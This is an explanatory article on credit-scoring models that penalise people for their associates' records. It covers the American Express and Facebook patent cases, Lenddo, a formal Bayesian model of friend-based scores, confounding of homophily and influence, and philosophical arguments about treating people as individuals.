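# Guilt by association in learned predictors and how to detect it

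## What it means for a model to penalise people for their associates

Lenders, police forces and courts use statistical models to predict what a person will do, such as repay a loan or commit another offence. Most of these models use only facts about that person, but some also use relational data, which record links between people (friendships, phone calls, payments, shared schools, joint arrests) as well as facts about each of them. A model that uses such data can penalise someone for their associates by giving them a worse score than they would get if the people linked to them had better records. Those people may be friends and relatives, or strangers who use the same shop or attended the same college.

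In the best-known early case, a lender penalised a customer partly because of how strangers had repaid their debts. In October 2008 Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, received a letter from American Express saying it had cut his credit card limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One reason it gave was that "other customers who have used their card at establishments where you recently shopped" had "a poor repayment history with American Express". Johnson had a credit score of 764 out of 850 and, by his own account, had never paid late, according to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009). Such a cut can also make a borrower look worse to other lenders, because credit scores depend partly on how much of the available credit a person is using.

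American Express would not tell Johnson which shops had counted against him. He guessed it was a Wal-Mart near his home, where he had first used the card that September, but nobody confirmed this. Two days after the broadcast, the company announced that it had dropped "shopping patterns" from its model. *'GMA' Gets Answers* (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009) reported its admission that these had been a "contributing factor" in some reductions. In The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009), a spokeswoman said that the letters "were wrong to imply we were looking at specific merchants", and that the main factor was debt relative to the customer's means. So other customers' repayments did enter the model, but outsiders never learned how finely it sorted shops, or how much of Johnson's $7,000 cut was due to where he shopped. The company had also cited his debt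 level, repayment history and length of credit history. Two years later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that it had not restored his limit.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* examined whether card issuers were using the identity or location of merchants in this way, and the central bank described the practice as rare, according to ATM Marketplace's *Credit card companies profiling users* (2010).

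### From shoppers to friends

On 4 August 2015 Facebook obtained a patent that would let a lender do something similar with an applicant's friends. Fortune (2015) traced it to a portfolio that Facebook had bought in 2010, for $40 million, from Friendster, an earlier social network. Most of the document concerns spam, and lending is the last of its four uses. A later application in the same patent family, *Authorization and Authentication Based on an Individual's Social Network* (2016), sets out the steps:

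1. The lender asks the social network for a map of the applicant's connections.
2. It drops anyone whom it can reach only by passing through a contact of a person the applicant has blocked.
3. It collects the credit ratings of everyone who remains, and gives each rating a weight that shrinks with distance from the applicant.
4. It averages the ratings and rejects the application if the average falls short of a minimum.

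The example weight is 1/10^N, where N is the number of steps between the two people, so a friend counts for 0.1 and a friend of a friend for 0.01. Suppose an applicant has two friends with ratings of 700 and 560, and one friend of a friend with a rating of 800. Taken as a weighted mean, the average is (70 + 56 + 8) / 0.21, or about 638, so a lender with a minimum of 640 turns the applicant down. If the weaker friend's rating had been 700, the average would have been about 705 and the application would have gone forward. The applicant's own rating is not part of this calculation and can matter only if the lender goes on to consider the application.

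A month after the grant, Parker (2015), in *The Brave New World of Discrimination*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that nobody had yet used the patent. Facebook had restricted what outside companies could collect about its members in May 2015, and by February 2016 online lenders had given up their plans to score people from their profiles, as Lorenzetti (2016) reported in *Lenders Are Dropping Plans to Judge You by Your Facebook Friends*. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had also hinted that it might regulate a social network as a credit bureau if lenders used its data this way. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now forbids developers to use its platform data to decide who gets credit, or on what terms. The patent would ordinarily have expired in July 2024, twenty years after the earliest filing in its family.

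Lenddo, a company based in Singapore, used loan applicants' social connections to help predict whether they would repay. It began lending in the Philippines in 2011 and soon expanded to Colombia and Mexico, where many people had no credit record. Applicants gave it access to their social media accounts. Its co-founder Jeff Stewart called the method "PageRank for people", after the way Google ranks a page by the pages that link to it, and said that friends, friends of friends and even the next circle out helped to predict repayment. Privacy International's *Fintech's dirty little secret?* reports that the company also looked at how people interacted, since a Facebook connection alone is of little use to a lender.

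Lenddo's borrowers could also affect the scores of people they knew. According to a Harvard profile of the company, each borrower named at least three people as a "Trusted Network", and those people's scores fell if the borrower failed to repay. The profile describes this as a way to get friends and family to press the borrower to repay, and reports that Lenddo's default rates were lower than the microfinance average. The lower default rates don't show that friends' records predict repayment, because this pressure alone could explain them.

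Lenddo made nearly 16,000 loans, according to the International Telecommunication Union's *The Digital Financial Services (DFS) Ecosystem*. Around the start of 2015 it stopped lending and began selling its scores to banks and other firms. By then it claimed to be analysing about 113 million relationships among more than 120 million profiles. It had processed only about five million credit applications by 2017, and Privacy International inferred that most of the profiles belonged to people who had never been its customers. Lenddo merged with another scoring company in 2017. The combined firm appears to have closed since, although LenddoEFL's *Our Story* still describes it as operating.

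### Three routes into a score

Lenders have a reason to want such data. People tend to have ties with others who resemble them, a pattern called homophily. If this extends to paying bills, a friend's record carries some information about a borrower who has no record of their own. But in Mother Jones' *Your Facebook Friends Could Soon Prevent You From Getting a Loan* (2013), the credit specialist John Ulzheimer doubted that social data reliably indicate whether someone will repay on time. The same article noted that people could game the system by choosing whom to keep as Facebook friends, a response that Yanhao Wei and colleagues later built into a formal model.

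The simplest way to use associates is as a **direct input**. Someone at the lender chooses to compute a number from friends' records and include it in the score, as with the average rating in the Facebook patent. Because a person chose the formula, an auditor with the list of inputs can find the number and ask for its removal.

A **group-average variable** gives a person the average record of a group they belong to. It is easier to overlook because it looks like a fact about the applicant. Suppose that 12 in 100 former students of one college default on their loans, and 4 in 100 of another. The model would receive a 12 for a graduate of the first and a 4 for a graduate of the second, even if the two had the same income and payment history and neither had ever met a defaulter. A variable of this kind figured in Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. American Express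 seems to have used shopping data in much the same way, and it was also looking at home prices in a customer's area. Robert Manning, a longtime critic of the card industry, told the New York Times that this reasoning rested on an "ecological fallacy", the error of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. For example, a careful person who moves to a discount shop in a recession may look like one who is running out of money.

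The line between penalising people for their own behaviour and penalising them for their associates is less sharp than it looks. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued CompuCredit, a card company for people with poor credit, for failing to disclose that it penalised customers who paid for such things as marriage counselling or tyre retreading. Those were the customers' own purchases, but a lender would normally learn that marriage counselling is a bad sign from the repayments of other people who had paid for it. Every statistical score draws on other people in this way, and a model with a separate learned weight for every shop could end up very close to one that contains each shop's average default rate. The two differ in practice when a person's own data stay fixed and somebody else's record gets worse. A score built on a group average drops as soon as the lender updates the average,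 while a rule like CompuCredit's gives the same result until someone refits the model.

In a **network model**, the developer supplies the links and the past outcomes, and training determines how much the neighbours count. The usual modern form is the graph neural network, a model that computes each person's prediction partly from the data of the people linked to them. The step that mixes each person's data with that of their neighbours is called message passing. Stripped to its simplest form, with one fact per person, it amounts to

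score = a × (own record) + b × (average record of neighbours)

Training picks the values of a and b that best fit past repayments. Suppose a takes off 10 points for each payment the borrower has missed, and b takes off 4 for each missed payment in the neighbours' average. A borrower who has never missed a payment, but whose friends have each missed three, then loses 12 points. A second round of message passing adds the records of friends of friends. Real models contain thousands of weights or more, spread over several layers, so there may be no single term that an auditor could remove to end the penalty.

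Lenddo is the closest example among early lenders. Its model used more than 17,000 variables, and Stewart told Wired that, to test its theory, the company had deliberately lent to people it expected to default, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why your Facebook profile may be more important than your credit score* reports. Public accounts describe the data in some detail but do not specify whether the model was a graph neural network.

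### Two complaints that come apart

Critics of these systems tend to combine two complaints. The first is that the lender judges a person by someone else's conduct. The second is that the score reproduces gaps by race or another protected characteristic, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. In American credit law these traits include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Nextgov's *How Algorithms Can Bring Down Minorities' Credit Scores* moves from "guilt by association" to the danger that friends of the same race will bring race back into lending, and Parker's article on the patent does the same within a paragraph.

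A lender that refuses anyone whose brother or sister has defaulted can penalise people for their associates without creating a racial gap. Suppose it has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and 100 in each group have a sibling who has defaulted. It refuses 10 per cent of each group, including a woman who has paid every bill for twenty years but whose brother has defaulted.

A second lender ignores applicants' relatives and friends and refuses anyone whose own credit history is shorter than three years. This rules out 300 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of the 1,000 white ones. The gap is large, but the lender penalises nobody for an associate's record. Conventional credit scores, which are based on a person's own accounts, show similar gaps. A 2007 Federal Reserve report, cited by Nextgov, found lower scores among Black and Hispanic people than among white and Asian people.

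The complaints overlap when people's friends tend to be of their own race. Friends' average rating then becomes a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic and lets a model treat people differently based on it. Parker worried that creditworthy people of colour would lose loans because they know other people of colour whose scores are low after decades of discrimination in lending. Popular Science's *Facebook Could Check Your Loan Applications Against Your Friends' Credit* called the prospect "friendlining", after redlining, the now illegal practice of refusing mortgages in neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

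Distinguishing the complaints matters because a remedy for one may not address the other. Deleting all data on friends would satisfy the woman with the defaulting brother but would not change the three-year rule. Adjusting a model until it approves every group at the same rate would close the gap between groups, but the woman might still be refused. American Express's own letter supports the complaint about other people's conduct, while the evidence on race is weaker. The Federal Reserve's survey found that minority cardholders were more likely than white ones to have their limits cut, according to Consumerist's *Credit Cards Limits Reduced Based On What You Bought* (2010), but differences in debt or income could explain that as easily as shopping data could.

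Discrimination law centres on the complaint about groups and recognises two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender commits it by setting a higher minimum for friends' credit ratings when the applicant is Black, or by choosing to use friends' ratings in order to screen out Black applicants.

Disparate impact is discrimination by a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. In credit law it is called the effects test, and a claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Parker wrote in 2015 that the federal credit and housing statutes both recognised such claims, but a 2026 federal rule has since changed the position for credit.

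Neither doctrine helps the woman whose brother defaulted, because her lender applied one rule to everybody and refused applicants of both races at the same rate. She would need a law that specifically restricts judging people by their associates, like New York's 2019 law barring lenders from using the credit standing of people in a consumer's social network.

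## A formal model of credit scores that use friends' records

A lender that refuses a woman because of her brother's defaults may still be predicting well if siblings tend to handle debt alike. How much weight his record deserves depends on how similar the two are and how much the lender already knows from her own record. In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) built a model that gives an exact weight. Without using loan data, they derived what a lender should believe about an applicant after seeing friends' records, and then how people might change their friendships once they know that lenders look at those records.

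### From friendships to an estimate

Every person i in the model has a hidden creditworthiness, xᵢ. Higher values mean a better borrower, and across the population the values follow a bell curve centred on zero. The lender never sees xᵢ. It sees a record,

yᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is random error with variance 1/c. The number c is the precision of a record, and the model uses the same c for everybody. A long credit history would have a high c, and a few months of phone bills a low one.

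Any two people have a small chance of meeting. If i and j meet, they draw a random "match value", which stands for whatever else might make them get on, and they become friends if it exceeds the gap between xᵢ and xⱼ. The distribution of match values gives a simple formula:

probability of friendship after meeting = e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2)

Two people who meet always become friends if they are equally creditworthy. The chance falls to 61 per cent if their creditworthiness differs by 1, 14 per cent if it differs by 2, and about 1 per cent if it differs by 3. This is a pure form of homophily, because people choose friends directly by creditworthiness.

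The lender then infers the hidden values that would make the friendships and records likely. The friendship formula has the same shape as a bell curve for measurement error, so each friendship counts as if someone had measured the gap between the two friends' creditworthiness and found zero, with an error variance of 1.

Proposition 1 puts the pieces together. The lender's belief about everyone's creditworthiness is a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with

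(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = c + dᵢ

(Σ⁻¹)ᵢⱼ = −1 if i and j are friends, and 0 if they are not

μ = cΣy

Here y is the list of records and μ is the list of best estimates, which are used as the scores. The covariance matrix Σ, with inverse Σ⁻¹, describes how uncertain the estimates remain and how far they move together. dᵢ is the number of i's friends whose records the lender sees. The lender's information about i grows by c for her own record and by 1 for each friendship. The −1 entries link friends' estimates, so new information about one friend shifts the estimate for the other. Each row of cΣ gives the weight of every record in one person's score.

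Those rows can include weights on strangers' records. Suppose c = 1 and one person has three friends who don't know each other. Her score gives a weight of 0.4 to her own record and 0.2 to each friend's. Each friend's score gives 0.6 to his own record, 0.2 to hers, and 0.1 to each of the other two friends' records. The Facebook patent also gave less weight to more distant people, but by a fixed factor.

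Corollary 1 covers the simpler case in which the lender uses only the applicant and her direct friends:

ρᵢ = c + nᵢ × c/(c + 1)

μᵢ = (1/ρᵢ) × [c × yᵢ + c/(c + 1) × (sum of the friends' records)]

Here nᵢ is her number of friends, μᵢ is her score and ρᵢ is its precision, the inverse of the variance of the lender's remaining error. The fraction c/(c + 1) is the precision of one friend's record as evidence about her. The error in that record has variance 1/c, like the error in hers, and the difference between the friend and her has variance 1. These variances add up to (c + 1)/c, and the precision is the inverse of that sum.

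Rearranged, the formula gives her own record a weight of (c + 1)/(c + 1 + n) and each friend's record a weight of 1/(c + 1 + n), so her record counts as much as those of c + 1 friends. The formula has the same form as one round of message passing, except that its weights come from theory instead of training on past loans.

### An applicant with three friends

With c = 1, the weight on an applicant's own record is 2/(2 + n), where n is the number of her friends in the data. If her record is +1, she scores 1.0 with no friends in the data or with three friends at +1. With three friends at −1, she scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

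Wei and colleagues convert a score into a probability of repayment with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For this applicant, that probability falls from about 0.73 to 0.45. A lender that only wants to break even, and could earn nothing by investing elsewhere, would have to raise her interest rate from 37 to 122 per cent. They did not fit the scale to real borrowers, so the rates only illustrate the size of the effect within the model. The table shows the same applicant, with a record of +1, as she acquires more friends whose records are all −1.

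| Friends | Weight of her own record | Weight of each friend's record | Score | Probability of repayment | Lender's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.67 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The last column gives the lender's remaining uncertainty as a standard deviation, which depends only on the number of friends. Ten friends whose records contradict the applicant's make the lender exactly as confident as ten whose records match it. An underwriter might look more closely at such a conflict, but the formula does not flag it.

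The precision of records matters as much as the number of friends. If c = 9, the applicant's record counts as much as ten friends' records, and with three friends at −1 she still scores 0.54. If c is close to zero, her record counts for little more than one friend's. Friends' records therefore most affect the scores of people with little credit history, the customers that lenders such as Lenddo set out to reach.

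These weights assume that the difference in creditworthiness between friends has a variance of 1. If people pick friends for their taste in music and the typical difference is three times as large, a friend's record has a precision of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the applicant's own record should have a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.4. Only data on actual borrowers can show which weight is more accurate.

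### Better on average, worse for some

Corollary 1 implies that friends' records always help the lender on average, because ρᵢ rises with every friend. With c = 1, a score based only on a person's own record has an average squared error of 1.0, where the error is the gap between her score and her true creditworthiness. Adding three friends' records cuts the average squared error to 0.4.

An applicant whose true creditworthiness is +1 and whose three friends are truly at −1 will score −0.2 on average, which is 1.2 too low. The squared error is 1.44 from that bias plus 0.28 from the noise in the four records, or 1.72 in all. The network score is much less accurate for her than the one that ignored her friends.

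People like her are rare in the model. The network score does worse than the applicant's own record only when her friends differ from her by more than about 1.4 on average, which happens to about one in 70 people with three friends. But this assumes that friends are drawn independently. Real friends often come from the same street, school or family, so a person who differs from one of them will probably differ from the others too. If all three friends differed from her by the same amount, the network score would do worse for about one in six applicants. Its average squared error would be 0.64, still well below the 1.0 from using the applicant's own record alone, so a lender that checked only average accuracy would see an improvement.

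Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information*, found a more regular pattern of errors. Their model keeps creditworthiness within upper and lower limits and lets people form new ties in every period, according to the lender's latest published scores. For people well away from the limits, the network score was more accurate than the best unbiased estimate and converged to the true value as the network grew. Near the limits it stayed biased. The best borrowers can have only friends who are less creditworthy than they are, so their scores came out too low, and the weakest borrowers' scores came out too high for the opposite reason. In a simulation with 50 people, the bias remained after 15 rounds. Li and colleagues suggest scoring people at the extremes on their own finances alone, but this would be hard for a bank to do because it does not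 know who those people are.

*No credit history?* (2016), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, describes a simpler remedy, giving the applicant's own conduct more weight than her friends'. Suppose the weights were 0.7 for the applicant and 0.1 for each of three friends. The average squared error would be 0.55, which preserves three-quarters of the gain from using friends' records. The applicant with three unlike friends would score 0.4 instead of −0.2, and her squared error would fall from 1.72 to 0.88, slightly lower than if the lender had ignored her friends. At least in this model, limiting the weight on friends' records reduces accuracy only slightly and removes most of the damage.

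### What happens when people know

People who know that their friends' records affect their scores have a reason to choose friends differently. Wei and colleagues model this by having each person value both the enjoyment of friendships and a high score, with the score weighted by a number α. People then become pickier about friends less creditworthy than themselves. The chance of friendship after a meeting becomes e^(−λ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2), where λ measures how picky people are. When λ = 1, nobody takes the score into account.

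Both people must agree to a friendship, and this condition carries much of the argument. If anyone could link to anyone, everybody would link to the best borrowers and a link would tell the lender nothing. Given mutual consent, Proposition 3 states that when α is positive but smaller than N, the average number of friends in the original model, people settle on a level of pickiness λ* that satisfies

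1 < λ* < (1 − α/N)⁻²

For example, when N = 10 and α = 5, λ* lies between 1 and 4. The average number of friends falls to N/√λ*, which is between five and ten.

Selective friendship gives the lender fewer friends to learn from, but each one resembles the applicant more closely. Suppose people become so selective that they keep only five friends out of ten, which corresponds to λ = 4. The precision of the score then rises from 12 to 14 if records are precise (c = 4), but falls from 6 to 5 if they are noisy (c = 1). By Corollary 2, selective friendship makes scores more accurate on average if c is at least N/(N − α), and less accurate if c is 1 or below. For values of c in between, the effect depends on how selective people become.

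The paper emphasizes that scores can improve when people care little about them compared with their friendships, but this holds only if records are fairly precise to begin with. When c is 1 or less, selective friendship does not help the lender, however much or little people care about their scores, and such imprecise records are a common reason for looking at friends. The INFORMS release describes only the favourable case, in which people's friends become more like them and scores predict better.

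Borrowers gain nothing on average from being picky about friends. In a step of the proof printed with the working-paper version of *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015), a person's expected advantage from being picky depends on being pickier than everyone else, so it is zero once all apply the same rule. Each person has dropped some weaker borrowers, but some stronger borrowers have dropped her. People also lose some of the value they get from friendship itself. At λ = 4 that value, as the model measures it, is a quarter lower than when nobody thought about scores.

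### Low scorers who avoid each other

Wei and colleagues simplify creditworthiness to two types, high and low, to see who loses the most friends. Without credit scores, two people of the same type who meet always become friends, and people of different types sometimes do. Once both types want good scores, high types turn away more low types. Low types also begin to turn away other low types, because a friend with a bad record hurts anybody's score, and a low type often already has a bad record and needs friends with good records to offset it.

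As low types become more selective, this avoidance first raises their average score, because they have fewer friends with bad records, and then lowers it, because they have few friends at all. The lender knows that low types have fewer friends in this model, so having few friends counts against an applicant. If low types shun each other enough, an extra friend with a bad record can raise a score, since it shows that somebody accepted the applicant. Rejection by high types, by contrast, only lowers a low type's prospects.

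The result does not require high types to care about credit, since low types still avoid each other to some degree when only they need loans. It does assume that people can see each other's creditworthiness when they meet, which is a strong assumption outside a small town. In an extension where people judge each other with error, friends' records are less informative. Total isolation among low types is also stable, because if no low type ever accepts another, no single low type can gain by changing course. The model excludes such outcomes by assumption when all low types would be better off under another rule that each would be willing to keep.

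The economist Jean Tirole's *Digital Dystopia* also predicts that people will avoid associates who lower their ratings, but it starts from different assumptions. In the model, a government issues a public rating and lowers it for anyone who associates with dissenters. A friend's dissent reveals nothing about the person, and the penalty exists to create pressure. It works where people know each other mainly through ratings, because those with good ratings cut off dissenters and others stop dissenting for fear of losing company. In the basic version of the model, the policy changes nothing where people have close ties and judge each other at first hand. Friendships and family ties might therefore withstand a credit score based on associates' records better than online acquaintanceships would, though Tirole also finds that close ties can break in a society that has both close and distant ties.

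### When the pressure raises effort

Defenders of social scoring point to a benefit: people may pay more carefully if their friends' scores are at stake. Chrysanthos Dellarocas, one of the four authors of the credit model, said in the INFORMS release that "there will be a lot of pressure on me to behave responsibly". The model supports this under particular conditions. Low types can now work to become high types, and a person's effort is her probability of succeeding. Her best choice is

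effort = a/b + φ × (number of high-type friends + sum of low-type friends' efforts)

where a is the benefit of becoming a good borrower, b is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and φ is how much a friend's good standing, or hope of it, lowers that cost. The formula also requires φ to be small relative to how densely people are connected, or effort would feed on itself without limit.

In one of the paper's examples, four low types have a = 1, b = 5 and φ = 0.2. If none of them are friends, each makes an effort of 0.2 and so has a one in five chance of improving. If all four are friends, each makes an effort of 0.5. Both arrangements are stable. Isolated people stay isolated because a single new friendship would raise effort too little to outweigh the drawback of having a friend who is probably still a low type. The model does not predict which arrangement a real community would reach, and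 scoring that breaks up friendships among low types could push it towards the worse one.

The benefit comes almost entirely from φ, which is assumed to be positive. It also depends on which friends people prefer. In the example, everybody prefers high-type friends. If people instead prefer friends like themselves, a low type surrounded by others who make little effort will make less effort too, because success would set her apart from them. Pressure to repay, of the kind Lenddo relied on, can also work without this mechanism.

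The release also reports the authors' view that, with suitable regulation, better access to credit should outweigh the risks of segregation and discrimination. That judgement depends on the size of these effects, which the model does not estimate. Pinar Yildirim, another author, said in the same release that it was unclear how much segregation would increase.

### Why friends have similar records

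In the credit model, friends resemble each other because people choose friends like themselves, but there are other possible reasons. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the possibilities with the parental question of whether a child would jump off a bridge because a friend did. The child might follow the friend's example, the two might have become friends because both like thrills, or both might be standing on a bridge that is about to collapse. With loans, one friend's default may lead to another's, both may have been careless with money before they met, or the same factory may have laid them both off.

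Shalizi and Thomas explain why data usually can't show whether one friend's default caused the other's or a shared trait led to both, even when the order of the defaults is known. Suppose Joey defaults in March and his friend Ian defaults in June. Joey's default is evidence that he has some trait the data do not record, such as a taste for risk. It is also evidence that Ian has the trait, because people with it tend to befriend each other, and the trait makes Ian likely to default. So Joey's default predicts Ian's even if it had no effect on him. Adjusting for Ian's earlier payments doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden trait continues to act after them. Adjusting for age, income or anything else on file doesn't solve it either, unless those facts capture everything about the trait that affects the friendship or everything about it that affects the default.

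Other researchers had proposed a test based on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while shared traits should produce equal apparent effects in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tried this test on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. A hidden trait drove both friendships and outcomes, and people tended to name friends whose trait was near the middle of the range. Across 5,000 runs, the estimated effect of the named friend on the person who named them averaged 0.026, against 0.002 in the other direction. The difference had the sign expected from influence in about 77 per cent of runs. Shalizi and Thomas chose the setup to show that the test can fail, so the result does not measure how often it fails in practice.

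The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that researchers generally cannot tell from data on individuals and their groups whether a group's average behaviour affects its members, unless they make strong assumptions. A college's default rate may therefore predict a graduate's repayment even if a lender cannot tell whether the college changed its students' habits or admitted people who already had them.

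Copying between friends can also make group membership look like a cause of behavior. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas divided people into two social groups, with most friendships inside each group, and assigned each person one of two options at random. From then on, people almost always copied a randomly chosen friend. Group membership had no effect on the choice, but it soon predicted the choice, because copying made each group more uniform. In the run they plotted, the direction of the association later reversed. If repayment habits spread this way, a model trained on them could rate a group as risky even though membership has no effect on repayment, and that rating could be wrong a few years later.

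An experiment that changes one friend's situation at random would separate influence from other explanations, but lenders rarely run one. Shalizi and Thomas suggest partial remedies, such as calculating the largest and smallest influence consistent with the data, or using the clusters in a network as a stand-in for hidden traits. In a 2023 paper, Edward McFowland and Shalizi try to infer people's hidden positions in a network and estimate influence after allowing for them (listed in Shalizi's reading list, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*).

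A lender that only wants to predict might not care why friends' records are informative, because they predict equally well whatever the cause, as long as the cause keeps operating the same way. The cause matters once conditions change or somebody acts on the score.

If likeness explains the pattern, a friend's record is evidence of something lasting about the applicant. It is useful when she has little credit history and should matter less as her own history grows. A friend's bankruptcy after an illness is not evidence about her, but her score would still fall under Corollary 1, because the formula treats every bad record as partly a sign of low creditworthiness.

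When a factory closes and two friends miss payments in the same month, a lender is better served by data on their shared circumstances than by a friend's record. The local unemployment rate would be as informative, would be available for applicants whose friends the lender cannot see, and would fall when the jobs came back. But the friend's missed payments would stay on file and could count against an applicant who had since moved to another city.

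If borrowers influence their friends, each one's risk depends partly on how the lender treats the others. A borrower in trouble might ask friends for money, or make default seem normal to them, so an easier repayment plan for one person could protect several loans. Dropping a friend with bad financial habits makes an applicant a safer borrower only if those habits were influencing her. If the two were merely alike from the start, she is as likely to default as before, and the lender has lost evidence about her.

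## Is an accurate penalty for associates still unfair?

Suppose a lender has correctly measured how often siblings' defaults go together, even if it doesn't know why they do. It has 1,000 applicants with clean payment records. Of the 900 who have no brother or sister in default, 4 per cent will fail to repay. Of the other 100, 12 per cent will. Nora, one of the 100, has paid every bill for twenty years, but her score falls because her brother defaulted. Another applicant, Ruth, has paid late several times. Borrowers with records like hers also default 12 per cent of the time, so her score falls to the same level. Many people would feel that Nora has a complaint and Ruth does not, although the lender's estimate is equally accurate for both.

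### The case for using the signal

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended such estimates in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that judgements about particular people always rest on generalisations about others, even when they feel individual. A generalisation can be worth using even if it is false of most members of the group, as long as it is "nonspurious", meaning that the trait is more common inside the group than outside it. A sibling's default passes this test. Of the 100 applicants like Nora, 88 will repay, but the group defaults at three times the rate of the 900.

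On this view, Ruth's case is no different in kind. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". The word suggests that the two are a couple only because people outside relationships seldom use it. Ruth's late payments likewise predict default only because other people who paid late went on to default.

Ignoring the signal also costs other borrowers money. Take a one-year loan of $1,000, and assume that a borrower who defaults pays back nothing and that the lender has no other costs. To break even, the lender must charge $41.67 in interest to each of the 900 and $136.36 to each of the 100. If it cannot look at siblings' records, it must charge everyone $50.42, so each of the 900 pays $8.75 more and each of the 100 pays about $86 less. Defenders of the signal can fairly ask why the 900 should pay the extra. A critic can answer that an extra $8.75 each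 for many people is easier to bear than an extra $86 each for a few, most of whom will repay.

*The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, a blog post that broadly defends the practice, accepts that some people have promised not to use certain accurate information. Professors could make better predictions if they combined classroom performance with outside facts about a student, but universities sell a judgement of the student's own work. Lenders have made no such promise, so a critic needs another reason to restrict them.

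The argument from financial inclusion concerns people with little or no credit history. Many are students, immigrants, or people who are widowed or newly divorced, and some turn to payday loans with very high charges because they can't get ordinary credit. Some of these people would be excellent customers. Langenbucher (2023), in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, calls these customers the "invisible prime" and explains that lenders used to pass them over because finding them cost more than their loans would earn. Cheap data and machine learning have lowered that cost. In the New York Times' *Is Big Data Spreading Inequality?* (2014), Jake Rosenberg of the online lender LendUp argued that companies like his were creating new data on the credit behaviour of borrowers with scarce histories.

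This argument supports new data in general more strongly than it supports data on associates. Rosenberg was discussing borrowers' own behaviour, and one of Langenbucher's examples is an applicant's cash flow. A lender that wants to count friends' records needs to show that those records improve the prediction even when it already has the applicant's bank transactions. Langenbucher also warns that minority borrowers may gain less than others from the new methods. And the argument doesn't apply to Nora, who has twenty years of history.

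### Treatment as an individual

Nora might say that the lender never really looked at her. As an argument, the complaint is:

1. Everyone has a claim to treatment as an individual.
2. A lender that marks Nora down for her brother's default treats her as one more person with a defaulting relative.
3. So the lender wrongs her, even if its estimate is accurate.

A penalty for associates can be unfair even when it is accurate. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) discusses Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose managers told staff in 1965 not to serve troublemakers. The staff turned away anyone who looked gay. Protesters asked Dewey's to judge customers by their conduct, and Beeghly points out that their complaint would stand even if young gay customers had been rowdier on average.

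But if treating people as individuals means never judging them by a group they belong to, the claim is too broad. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket and asks someone in a uniform for help. The child judges a stranger entirely by group membership and wrongs nobody. The argument therefore depends on what "as an individual" means.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. This definition makes the claim much weaker, because a lender that could easily see the brother's default would fail to treat Nora as an individual by ignoring it. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson replied that the definition turns a complaint about how one person relates to another into merely a general duty to check the evidence.

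Eidelson (2013) argues in *Treating People as Individuals* that we can generalise about people and still treat them as individuals, but that we owe them respect for a morally important property of persons, which he explains through the idea of autonomy. In practice, this forbids treating group membership as decisive evidence of what someone will choose to do. The method in the Facebook patent seems to fail that test, because it can reject an applicant on her friends' average rating before anyone considers her own. A score that gives most weight to Nora's twenty years of payments, and a little to her brother's default, could pass.

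Autonomy does not distinguish Nora's case from Ruth's, however. In 1991 David Wasserman objected to reasoning that ignores a person's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". That objection covers both cases, since Nora may differ from her brother and Ruth may have changed since she last paid late. *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, by Munch and Knudsen, quotes Wasserman but proposes agency as the test instead, so that treating someone as an individual means attending to what that person does, believes and intends. Ruth's late payments are her own acts, but the default counted against Nora is her brother's.

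This is the best reply to the claim that all evidence is statistical. Both facts are evidence about the borrower, but only Ruth's is evidence of something the borrower did. The distinction is not always clear. Ruth may have missed her payments while in hospital. Nora may run a shop with her brother, and then a default on the shop's loan is partly hers. Munch and Knudsen allow for cases like the shop, because people sometimes act as a group, and treating them only as separate individuals can then be a mistake.

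The objection is weakest for applicants with no history, because the lender has no record of their choices that it could ignore. Their scores also depend most on their associates. If the objection is to statistical representation itself, it applies to Ruth too. Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, argue that machine learning turns everyone into a "statistical individual", which differs significantly from our ordinary idea of a person.

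### A price on having a brother

In *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*, the legal scholars Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz are more concerned with what such scores do to relationships. They argue that ties to people of different means provide information and help, and give poor people a way to move up. A score that penalizes borrowers for ties to people in financial trouble gives them a reason to drop those ties. People should not have to choose between their friends and a better interest rate, even if the rate reflects their risk accurately. Lenders should therefore generally leave social ties out of credit decisions.

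They expect borrowers to cut online ties with people who go bankrupt or lose their jobs, and they expect this to harm offline friendships. Their evidence is indirect. For instance, students edit their social media accounts before applying to universities, which shows that people tidy their profiles when something is at stake, but not that they will give up friends for a cheaper loan. The formal model of friendship and credit does make a similar prediction, however.

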